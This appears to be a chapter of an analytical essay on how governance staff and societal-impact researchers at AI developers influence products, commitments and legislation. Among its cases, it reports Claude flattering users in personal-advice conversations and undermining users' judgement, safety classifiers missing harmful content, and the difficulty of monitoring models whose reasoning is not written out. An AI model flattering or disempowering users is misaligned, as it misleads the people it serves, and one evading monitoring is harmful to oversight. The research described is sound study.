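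These explanations overlap, since very large contracts are usually general ones. The seniority of the decision-maker probably matters too. A cloud committee can reject a bank's project by itself, but a chief executive will decide whether to sign an agreement with the Pentagon and may treat the reviewers' opinion as one consideration among many. Nine cases, most of them known through leaks or company announcements, aren't enough to separate the effects of size, purpose and seniority. But they suggest that a company can avoid most of its own review, whether or not it intends to, by selling general access instead of a particular product.

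Reviewers can recover some of that control if the contract lets the company investigate and withdraw later. Microsoft had sold general cloud services to Israel's defence ministry. When reporters identified a use that broke its rules, Microsoft could examine its own business records and switch services off. Google will be much less able to do this under its classified agreement, because it can't see most of what the Pentagon does with Gemini and has agreed that it can't veto lawful uses.

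## Research on societal effects and its path into products

A company that sells general access to a model mostly finds out what people do with it by studying their use afterwards. At AI developers, much of that work falls to societal-impact researchers. They rarely have a threshold or contract rule to invoke, so a finding has to pass through several steps before it changes a product, and it can fail at any of them:

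1. Somebody chooses a question. Researchers may avoid one whose answer could embarrass their employer.
2. The researchers obtain data. Privacy promises and contracts with business customers can put the relevant conversations out of reach.
3. They show the results to colleagues. The people who could act may be too busy to look, or may not know that the study exists.
4. A product manager or policy owner decides whether to act. The fix may hurt a figure that this person has to improve.
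5. The company publishes the work or holds it back. If it holds the work back, outsiders can't ask why nothing changed.

### How Clio groups conversations

Before Claude went on sale in 2023, Anthropic's Societal Impacts team tested models and tried to guess how people would use them. According to Field's (2025) profile of the team for The Verge, *It’s their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, millions of people were soon using Claude in ways the team couldn't see. Reading their conversations would have been intrusive, and there were far too many to read.

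The team built a tool called Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe in detail. Claude reads each conversation and writes a short answer to a question about it, such as what the user wanted done. Another model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for answers with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then groups conversations with similar embeddings. Claude gives each group a title and a summary, and analysts browse those instead of the conversations.

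In a test on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio identified the correct broad category 94% of the time. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a small team could afford to ask many questions.

Clio protects privacy in four ways. Claude leaves private details out of each summary, and Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Claude omits private details again when it describes a group, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain them. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the groups that remained. But these protections are not mathematically guaranteed, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies how to extract private information from such summaries, has challenged them.

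Anthropic relaxes some of the protections when it uses Clio to look for misuse. It turns off the minimum group size and the final check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to accounts. If three accounts held 5,000 nearly identical conversations, for example, a research run would discard that group because it might identify somebody, but abuse investigators want to find that pattern.

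### The misuse Clio uncovered

Tamkin and colleagues describe three cases in which Anthropic removed accounts after Clio flagged a suspicious group and staff investigated. In one, a network of automated accounts used Claude to produce keywords for search-engine spam. No single conversation broke the rules, and the abuse became visible only when Clio compared many accounts. In another, accounts used the same elaborate prompt to generate sexual role-play, and in the third, several accounts were reselling access to Claude.

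The researchers also used Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers, the programs that flag harmful conversations. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material. They flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group that Clio labelled as unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged conversations about job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

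Anthropic responded by improving its detection of coordinated misuse, according to Field. Miles McCain, who built Clio, told her the company had made the tool an important part of its safety monitoring. It is unclear how far Anthropic closed each gap in its classifiers.

This is good evidence of influence because the findings came first, the company acted on them, and simpler tools would have missed some of the networks. It was also an easy case, because spammers and resellers cost Anthropic money and nobody inside the company had a reason to defend them. The staff who could act on the findings wanted them and sat a couple of rows of desks away from the researchers. Two co-founders, Jack Clark and Jared Kaplan, co-wrote the paper, so leadership already knew about the work.

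### From safeguards to the product itself

Changing Claude itself was harder. Most team members told Field they wanted the company to use their research more, both in training models and in products such as the Claude chatbot and Claude Code, its programming tool. Deep Ganguli, who leads the team, met Kaplan every month and often discussed how to achieve this. Ganguli didn't speak regularly to Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Amodei once messaged him to suggest studying AI's economic effects, unaware that the team was already discussing how to do it.

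Anthropic's public relations staff stayed with Field throughout her visit, so the team's praise for its leadership is less informative, including Ganguli's statement that he had never felt unsupported in four years. The team's complaint about products is more credible because its members made it in front of the public relations staff.

A study of flattery is the best evidence of a change since then. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined a million conversations from March and April and found roughly 38,000 in which users wanted advice on a personal decision. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was even higher for spirituality, at 38%, but relationships came up much more often and produced more flattery in total, so the team chose to work on relationships.

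The researchers found that Claude gave in more often when users pushed back, for example by criticising its first answer or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. They invented scenarios based on these patterns. Claude wrote two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behaviour. Anthropic used the results to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview.

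The researchers tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which older versions had flattered the user, so the new models had to change course partway through. On relationship questions, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic said it couldn't tell how much the new training data had contributed, because many things change between models.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so it can't have trained the model on findings from the full March and April sample. The training probably drew on an earlier round of the same analysis. Even so, Anthropic had turned a pattern in users' conversations into training material for a new model, as the staff had asked. The research may have had less influence than this suggests, because Anthropic already measured sycophancy and OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o had shown every developer the damage sycophancy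 could do.

Other, weaker evidence points the same way. When Anthropic formed the Anthropic Institute, it hired Zoë Hitzig, who had resigned from OpenAI over adverts, to connect its economic research to model training and development. In July Anthropic introduced a dashboard that shows people how they use Claude and lets them set quiet hours or reminders to take a break. Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) traces the idea to interviews with users. People can dismiss the reminders, so the feature probably reduced use of Claude only slightly. By November the team had written on its own page that Anthropic acts on the team's findings by changing Claude's behaviour, creating new tests and improving products.

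A finding that threatened a product's popularity would be a harder test of whether research influences products. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), published by its Alignment team, examined 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude was undermining users' own judgement. Severe potential to distort someone's view of reality appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, and milder problems in one in 50 to one in 70, according to The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*. The rate of moderate and severe cases rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't establish why.

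Users gave the riskier conversations higher approval ratings, as NDTV's *What Mrinak Sharma Was Working On Before Quitting Anthropic* reported. A product manager who judges Claude by those ratings would see a successful fix as a decline in quality. Anthropic published the result anyway, but that was a much smaller sacrifice than accepting lower ratings across a whole product.

Findings about employment have had even less visible effect. In March 2026, Hvylya noted that Ganguli's team was still studying AI's effect on jobs while Anthropic released models weeks apart. This suggests that a team can study a problem for years without having a say in the decisions that cause it. It doesn't mean that leadership rejected the team's advice, because no public evidence shows that the team asked for a slower pace.

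### OpenAI's economists and the charge of advocacy

OpenAI began its economic research publicly with *A research agenda for assessing the economic impacts of code generation models* (2022), which invited outsiders to help measure how its programming model, Codex, might affect workers and firms. A year later, OpenAI staff and outside co-authors estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers. The estimate was uncomfortable for a company selling such models, but it could also help market them as useful.

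Tom Cunningham, an economist on the team, left in September 2025. In his farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which cited Wired. Wired's sources said the company had become more guarded about publishing negative findings, such as figures on the jobs AI might replace. At least one other member of the team had left. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reported that Cunningham went to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

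OpenAI replied that the team rigorously analyzed how AI was shaping the economy, including where it might cause disruption. After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a memo that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them. He reasoned that OpenAI was putting AI into the world and people expected it to take responsibility for the results. That is a fair point about what a company owes the public but a poor reason to withhold a finding, because governments need to know how many jobs are at risk before they can judge whether OpenAI's solutions are adequate.

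Others had made similar complaints before Cunningham. In an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher, described a "chilling effect" on staff trying to publish research on AGI risks. He said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company considered rigorous debate about risks crucial. Miles Brundage also cited limits on publishing as a reason for leaving in October 2024.

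All three men had left and had some reason to justify leaving. But they had worked on different subjects and made the same complaint over about 18 months, so one person's quarrel with a manager is unlikely to explain it. In their accounts, one governance team restrained others. Lobbyists shape the company's policy positions, and a study forecasting large job losses would make their work harder.

OpenAI's later output doesn't settle the matter. Its chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, told central bankers in June 2026 that job losses in software had not materialised as many people expected, as 杨 reported in *AI会带来失业？*. In November his team's research appeared alongside an expansion of free ChatGPT access for scientists. Researchers in a pilot had estimated that the same work would have taken nearly twice as long without AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly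 halves research time*. Both findings suit the company and could be true, but the second relies on participants' own guesses.

OpenAI has also shown some signs of openness. In 2026 it started a programme to support outside economic research, and it hosts essays by employees on a platform for independent views. In *The future of the firm*, published there, Asirvatham and Mokski ask whether AI will widen differences in pay and leave workers with less control. They state that the opinions are theirs and not OpenAI's, which lets the company air the question without endorsing an answer.

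An OpenAI job advertisement said the team's findings would help shape the company's "internal strategy" as well as public discussion. The team's public work is easy to find, but no known decision about a product or release can be traced to the team. Other developers are also hiring prominent economists, at salaries few universities can match. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, hopes the companies don't want economists only to promote the companies' views, as quoted in Exame's *Empresas de IA estão contratando os melhores economistas do mundo* (2026).

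### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru in 2020 began over a paper on the dangers of ever larger language models. Gebru, who led the company's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, wrote it with Mitchell, the University of Washington linguist Emily Bender, and others. They warned about the energy used in training and the prejudice absorbed from vast collections of unexamined web text. They also argued that readers would mistake fluent output for understanding, and compared the models to "stochastic parrots" that assemble likely sequences of words without regard to meaning. Google was already using such models in its search engine.

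Gebru said that Google had approved the paper internally before managers told her in November to withdraw it or remove the employees' names. They would not tell her who had objected. She said she would comply if Google met certain conditions, including explaining the review, and would otherwise agree a date to leave. She also criticised the company's treatment of women and minority staff in an email to colleagues. In early December Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but Gebru says Google fired her.

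Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said instead that the authors had submitted the paper a day before the conference deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. He said it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and so fell short of Google's standard for publication. Colleagues replied that Google had rarely enforced the two-week rule. One researcher said that reviewers had always checked his papers for confidential material and never for the quality of the literature review.

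The two accounts of Gebru's departure differ mainly in what they call the same events. Gebru had raised the possibility of leaving, and Google chose to make her departure immediate. Dean's explanation for the demand to withdraw the paper is incomplete. Missing references are an odd reason to demand a withdrawal because an author can add them in an afternoon, and the conference's reviewers had accepted the paper.

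Reuters reported later that month that Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics" earlier in 2020. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying subjects such as facial analysis or the classification of people by race. In at least three cases, reviewers had asked researchers not to portray Google's technology negatively, and a manager told researchers working on one paper to "strike a positive tone".

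In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. She had been searching her correspondence for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. That month research executives told staff they would change the review procedure by the middle of the year. A questionnaire would assess each project's risks, and most papers would need no extra vetting. Dean acknowledged that the sensitive-topics review had been confusing. The changes made the rules clearer, but Google could still block a paper.

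Commercial secrecy later became another obstacle. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. If societal research is delayed that long, a warning about a model may be published after the company has replaced it.

### Facebook's news feed

Facebook is the best-documented older case because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked thousands of pages of its internal research in 2021. The documents show that researchers repeatedly got as far as the fourth step.

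In January 2018 Facebook changed its news feed to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said this would be better for users' well-being. Internal documents reported by The Wall Street Journal show that staff were also worried about a fall in comments and posts. The new formula gave a post one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a plain reshare, and 30 for a substantial comment. Before adjustments for how well people knew each other, a post with 200 likes scored 200, while one with 20 likes, 40 angry reactions and 20 substantial comments scored 820.

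Facebook's researchers soon saw the effects. They found that false, hostile and violent material was unusually common among reshared posts. A political party in Poland told the company that it had moved from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative ones because of the new formula. The researchers and engineers proposed several remedies:

| Proposal | What Facebook did | Reason or result |
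|---|---|---|
| Limit the extra reach of a small number of hyperactive users | Adopted it at a fifth of the proposed strength, around 2018 | Policy staff questioned whether it was fair |
| Stop favouring civic and health posts likely to travel through long chains of reshares | Adopted it in spring 2020 | Tests had shown less false content |
| Do the same for all other posts | Refused in April 2020 | Zuckerberg would not accept a material loss of interactions |
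| Give angry reactions no weight | Adopted it in September 2020 | Users saw less misinformation and were just as active |

A memo by Anna Stepanov, who had presented the proposals to Zuckerberg, gives his reason for the refusal. He judged the researchers' fix by the same measure they were criticising. Because that measure counted heated exchanges as success, any remedy that worked by reducing them was likely to fail. Reviewers of a harmful feature need a different measure of its effects and the authority to have that measure considered.

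Delay can prolong harm, as Facebook's handling of the angry reaction shows. Its data scientists had confirmed by 2019 that posts attracting the reaction were more likely to contain misinformation. According to The Washington Post, the company reduced the reaction's weight in stages, removed it only in late 2020, and then found that user activity hadn't fallen. The expected trade-off with activity, which had slowed the decision, did not exist in this case, though nobody could have been sure of that without running the test.

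The first row of the table shows that governance staff do not always argue for restraint. Facebook's policy team in Washington, led by Joel Kaplan, had considerable influence and used it to weaken a proposed safeguard that would have reduced the reach of people who posted far more than others, many of them at the political extremes. Kaplan asked whether the proposal would be unfair to harmless enthusiasts, and colleagues expected it to affect conservative publishers most.

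Facebook responded to the leaks by saying that political divisions in many countries were growing long before it existed, and that any ranking formula will have some bad effects that a company must find and correct. Both statements are reasonable, but they don't explain why the company rejected a correction its own staff had already found.

### Publication as leverage

Publication gives researchers influence that their position in the company often doesn't. Gebru was working at Microsoft when she and Joy Buolamwini published a study of facial-analysis software. Microsoft announced improvements to its product within months, and the study later led the company to refuse to supply Californian police. An internal memo with the same figures might have led to the same improvements, but customers, legislators and rival companies couldn't have asked about it.

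Leaked research can also affect product decisions. In September 2021, Facebook paused its plan for a children's version of Instagram, less than two weeks after The Wall Street Journal described the company's research on Instagram and teenage girls. Executives had known about much of that research for more than a year.

Companies respond to this leverage by controlling the research more tightly. After the 2021 leak, Facebook closed some internal discussion groups on platform safety to most employees. In 2025, current and former staff of Meta (formerly Facebook) told the US Congress that the company's lawyers had screened and sometimes blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since 2022. If the staff are right, the leak helped the public but made it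 harder for later researchers to uncover similar problems.

Selective publication can mislead even when every study is sound. Suppose a company completes ten studies, six with favourable results and four with unfavourable ones. It publishes five of the favourable studies and one of the unfavourable ones. Outsiders see favourable results in five of six studies, or 83%, when the true share is 60%. They can't correct for this unless the company also lists its unpublished studies.

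Researchers may also anticipate whether the company will approve their work and choose safer questions. Ganguli recruited two of his staff when they were considering graduate school, and their main worry was whether a company would let them publish inconvenient results. He told them that Anthropic had allowed this in his experience, and the Clio and disempowerment papers support his claim. But Anthropic must still approve the team's work, and none of the team's published findings has yet threatened a major source of income.

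Anthropic tested a partial remedy in 2026, when it let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR run their own studies through Clio, by then renamed Anthropic Insights. Each group analysed roughly 250,000 conversations without seeing the originals. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says the Societal Impacts team arranged this. The researchers could publish results that were inconvenient for the company. Anthropic kept the right to review their work only for users' privacy, information that could help people misuse Claude, its own confidential information, and accuracy (Anthropic, 2026).

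Objections about accuracy deserve particular scrutiny, because Google gave a similar reason for rejecting Gebru's paper and a company that wants to delay an unwelcome study can nearly always find a method to dispute. There is no sign that Anthropic did this. In each study, it altered or removed under 5% of the categories because they described ways around its safeguards, and it told the researchers which ones and why.

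The arrangement gives Anthropic less control over which questions researchers ask and which answers they publish. Anthropic still decides who gets the data, and the researchers have no say over what the company does next. Anthropic says the pilot was slow and expensive, and the company has not yet decided how far to expand it.

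## Safety commitments, policy positions and the laws behind them

Anthropic set the terms on which outside researchers studied its data, so it can decide whether to repeat the arrangement. Most of the rules that governance staff write have the same weakness, because the company can usually change them.

### How a rule binds later decisions

Governance staff are most likely to get a strict rule adopted before anyone builds the model it covers, because no launch date or revenue depends on the model yet. Once the model exists, staff can cite the rule instead of arguing for it again, and anyone who wants to go ahead despite the rule has to ask for an exception.

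But executives can also amend the rule, and they will be tempted to when following it costs more than changing it, so the rule is least reliable when the most money is at stake. Suppose breaking a promise would cost a company $100 million through lost trust, staff departures and attention from regulators. It would probably keep the promise if that meant a delay costing $20 million, but not if the delay cost $500 million.

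How hard a commitment is to change depends partly on its amendment procedure. A change is harder if an independent body has to approve it, or if the company has to publish its reasons before the new text takes effect. If leadership can rewrite the text on its own, little prevents a change, as Google's removal of its weapons pledge in 2025 shows.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and set safeguards for each. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models needed safeguards it did not yet have. The board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic had to publish the change before it took effect.

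The promise affected Anthropic's conduct. In May 2025 the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, so it used its level 3 safeguards for the first time when it released the model. The promise also gave staff who wanted tighter security and better filters a written requirement to cite.

The same launch exposed the weakness of the amendment rule. About a week beforehand, just as the level 3 security standard was about to apply, Anthropic narrowed it so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with special access who tries to steal the model. The change may have been sensible, since such people are very hard to stop.

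Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed the central promise.

| Question | 2023 policy | 2024 and 2025 versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does Anthropic pause? | When it lacks the safeguards a model requires | Much the same | When its leaders think it has a significant lead and the risk of catastrophe is significant |
| What if a rival is less careful? | Anthropic could loosen its limits only in an extreme emergency | It might lower its safeguards, but would admit this publicly and press for regulation | It makes no promise to pause without a lead |
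| What about safeguards for more dangerous future models? | Anthropic must have them | Anthropic must have them | Mostly recommendations for the whole industry, alongside public goals for Anthropic |

Jared Kaplan, the co-founder whom Anthropic had chosen in 2024 to carry out the policy, defended the change, telling Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors kept going. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the revision at Anthropic, also defended it publicly, arguing that rigid promises could direct effort towards compliance and away from the measures that would reduce risk the most. Anthropic added that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could achieve the strongest security by itself.

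Chris Painter, policy director of the evaluation non-profit METR, had seen a draft. He found the change understandable but took it as a sign that methods for controlling risk were falling behind the models. He warned that without a fixed threshold, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

The disagreement is mainly about what one company's pause would achieve. If Anthropic stopped and its rivals didn't, less careful developers might take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its income and its influence over the industry. But if every developer promises to pause only when it is clearly ahead, nobody has to pause in a close race, which is when the pressure to neglect safety is greatest. Executives can also easily interpret the new condition in their own favour, because they can rarely be certain how far a rival has got with an unreleased model.

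The rewrite is poor evidence that commercial staff defeated governance staff, because people responsible for the safety policy argued for rewriting it. It does show that the people who wrote the 2023 promise could not bind their successors, or even themselves, to it for three years.

Anthropic has since slowed down, though no rule clearly required it to. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Anthropic wanted at least six more weeks to protect the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and improve its alignment. Amodei denied that a security incident had caused the delay. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security and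 monitoring, and more than 100 others were due to follow.

Moving that many people is costly, so the delay was probably more than a gesture. Investors don't seem to have minded, as Anthropic's shares rose about 9% that day, according to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. It is unclear which staff, if any, persuaded Amodei.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

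OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed for a less careful rival since April 2025. The clause applies if another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that kind of danger, after rigorously confirming what has happened, on these conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
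- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning is that OpenAI's filters prevent less harm if anyone can already get dangerous help from another company's model. This is sometimes true, but a second unguarded model can still add to the danger, for example by being easier to use or by helping with a step where the first one fails.

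The condition that OpenAI stay ahead of the rival is also weaker than it looks. If OpenAI's filters stopped 95% of dangerous requests and the rival's stopped 60%, OpenAI could drop to 65% and still satisfy it. The main limit would then be the condition on overall risk, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition. Governance staff gain most from the duty to acknowledge the change publicly, because an executive who wants to weaken a safeguard has to be willing to defend the decision. OpenAI is not known to have used the clause.

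### Advising the company and lobbying for it

Policy staff deal with outside rules as well as internal ones. They tell executives what a proposed law would require and tell legislators what the company wants changed. The two jobs complement each other, since a lobbyist who understands the safety tests can explain which duties are practical. They also conflict when an adviser concludes that a strict law would make the company safer but has to ask legislators for a looser one.

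Anthropic's position on state law shows how far such advice can shift. In 2025 Jack Clark, then its head of policy, publicly criticised New York's proposed RAISE Act. He thought it defined safety incidents too broadly, gave developers too little time to report them, and could impose fines of millions of dollars for technical breaches. He wanted state rules to focus narrowly on transparency. By June 2026 Anthropic had concluded, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that transparency was "no longer sufficient". It opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a federal law at least as strong as the framework Anthropic proposed. Amodei called for mandatory testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

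### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) traces the bill to the June framework. That framework covered only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or whose annual spending on AI research exceeded $1 billion.

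According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, such developers would have to test their models, publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would register with the department and assess developers periodically. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger.

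The rules on halting a model caused most of the trouble. The government could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

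Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, pointed out further obstacles. The commerce secretary would have to approve the case personally and show that nothing less restrictive would work. Each order would expire after 45 days, so the department would have to prove its case nine times to stop a model for a full year. Wiblin doubted that a credible 10% chance of human extinction the following year would count as imminent.

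The draft would also override state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Another clause listed states' power to halt a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Wiblin noticed that this clause was not connected to the part of the bill that overrides state law, so as written, states would keep that power. He thought the drafters had probably meant to remove it.

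Most critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in the House in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called Anthropic's version much weaker. Under it, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what makes a model safe enough. The court would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of not issuing one.

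The draft had some merits. Hashim preferred its provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research to those in the FRONTIER Act. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, feared that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. But he called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Anthropic's draft was also not the only one to raise concerns about overriding state laws. The Institute for Law & AI had earlier wanted the draft behind the FRONTIER Act to override fewer of them.

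### Who shaped the draft, and what changed afterwards

It is unclear who at Anthropic wrote the text. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, defended the draft, and a spokesperson described it as consistent with the June framework, so federal policy staff probably had a large part in writing it, working from a position Amodei had already taken in public. It is also unclear whether risk-evaluation staff or the lawyers who deal with the Pentagon saw the draft. Wiblin complained that circulating it privately had made it hard for anyone, including other employees, to object.

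Either commercial interest or fear of this particular government would explain a bill that makes Anthropic's models hard to stop. The Pentagon had punished the company over its contract limits, and export controls had forced it to suspend two models from 12 June until 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Wiblin understood why Anthropic did not want to give the executive broad discretion. He thought the obvious answer was to let states keep their powers, or at least to let state attorneys general bring cases to the same court. The draft offered much less protection from a reckless developer than it gave Anthropic against an unfair official.

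Within days, Cimino conceded that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Amodei later said Anthropic could have handled the episode better, but blamed communication. By the time Wiblin wrote, the company had offered to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate shutdown mechanisms, but not to let them halt training or deployment.

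Amodei went further in his essay of 30 November, proposing minimum federal rules that states could exceed. Under his proposals, the government could block the training or deployment of a model whose abilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safeguards, and developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes his description of the proposals as "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation", so they do not yet replace the draft's legal text.

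Cimino made the promise only after the leak, which suggests that public criticism caused it. Staff may have pressed for the same changes inside the company, and outside criticism would have strengthened their case. But nobody has shown that staff objected before the draft went to Congress.

### What laws give internal staff

A law changes the position of governance staff because executives cannot amend it alone. But current laws impose only modest duties. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributed later state bills' emphasis on transparency partly to the dispute over that bill.

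| Measure | Date and status in December 2026 | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Signed in September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Attorney general; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Passed; start date — | — |
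| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Published in July 2025 | Voluntary, but the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act duties behind it since August 2026; fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026 | None |

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework, describe its internal governance for carrying it out, and follow it. A company that breaks its own framework can now face a penalty, whereas before 2026 it risked mainly embarrassment. It can still change the framework, but it must publish the new version and explain why within 30 days of a material change. Governance staff therefore have a stronger argument against quietly ignoring a rule than against openly weakening it.

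Companies can also choose which of their promises the law covers. TensorFeed notes that Anthropic keeps a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 separate from its broader scaling policy. Lawyers have reason to keep the legal document narrow, because breaking an ambitious promise in it could lead to a fine.

SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. A tester whose manager dismisses a warning can therefore use a legally required channel to reach the board. The law is less likely to protect societal-impact researchers, since studying jobs or emotional dependence does not usually count as managing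 catastrophic risk.

New York's law will also require frameworks and give developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to name senior staff responsible for compliance, but the governor negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's. According to Hashim, Anthropic's draft would override the frontier AI laws in California and New York, as well as Illinois' SB 315.

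The EU code is more specific about who should be responsible. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assign oversight of serious risks to a board committee or other independent body. At least one executive who does not run research or product development must monitor those risks. Signatories must also provide for internal or external assurance, a form of audit. They must tell staff every year how to report concerns and generally bring in independent evaluators for the most capable models.

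The separation of duties is directly relevant to the reorganisations at OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the code. OpenAI's safety staff report through Mia Glaese to the head of research, and Kaplan was both Anthropic's chief science officer and its responsible scaling officer. The companies may have named someone else to monitor risks for European purposes, but a governance team that wanted an independent risk officer could cite the code when asking for one.

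Fines under the state laws are small. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine equals about ten minutes of revenue, while a fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $1.5 billion. An investigation by a state attorney general may worry executives more than the fine, because it can expose internal documents.

The White House accord covers similar ground but has none of this legal force. Six companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. Staff can remind an executive of that promise, but they can't point to a regulator if the executive ignores them. According to InfoCom, Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company retreating from its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public. Nine months earlier, his company had given up its promise to pause.

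### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work within a company with access to its internal systems. They can help safety staff in a way a written rule can't, because they can examine the same evidence as management and publish a different conclusion.

METR had already reviewed some of Anthropic's work from outside. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of the February 2026 Risk Report. For that review, Anthropic gave METR a draft of its internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages it had removed from the public version. In an earlier review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6's sabotage risk, METR (2026) read the full text and assessed the scope of Anthropic's redactions and the reasons for them.

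In October Anthropic expanded METR's access, giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants outsiders to understand its systems about as well as it does.

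Anthropic withheld customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture, or internal design, of its models. The first two exclusions are ordinary, but architecture is more important because a new design can affect whether anyone can monitor a model. Current models write out much of their reasoning, which safety staff read for signs of bad intentions. A model designed to reason longer without writing down its steps would be harder to check, and METR might not know why.

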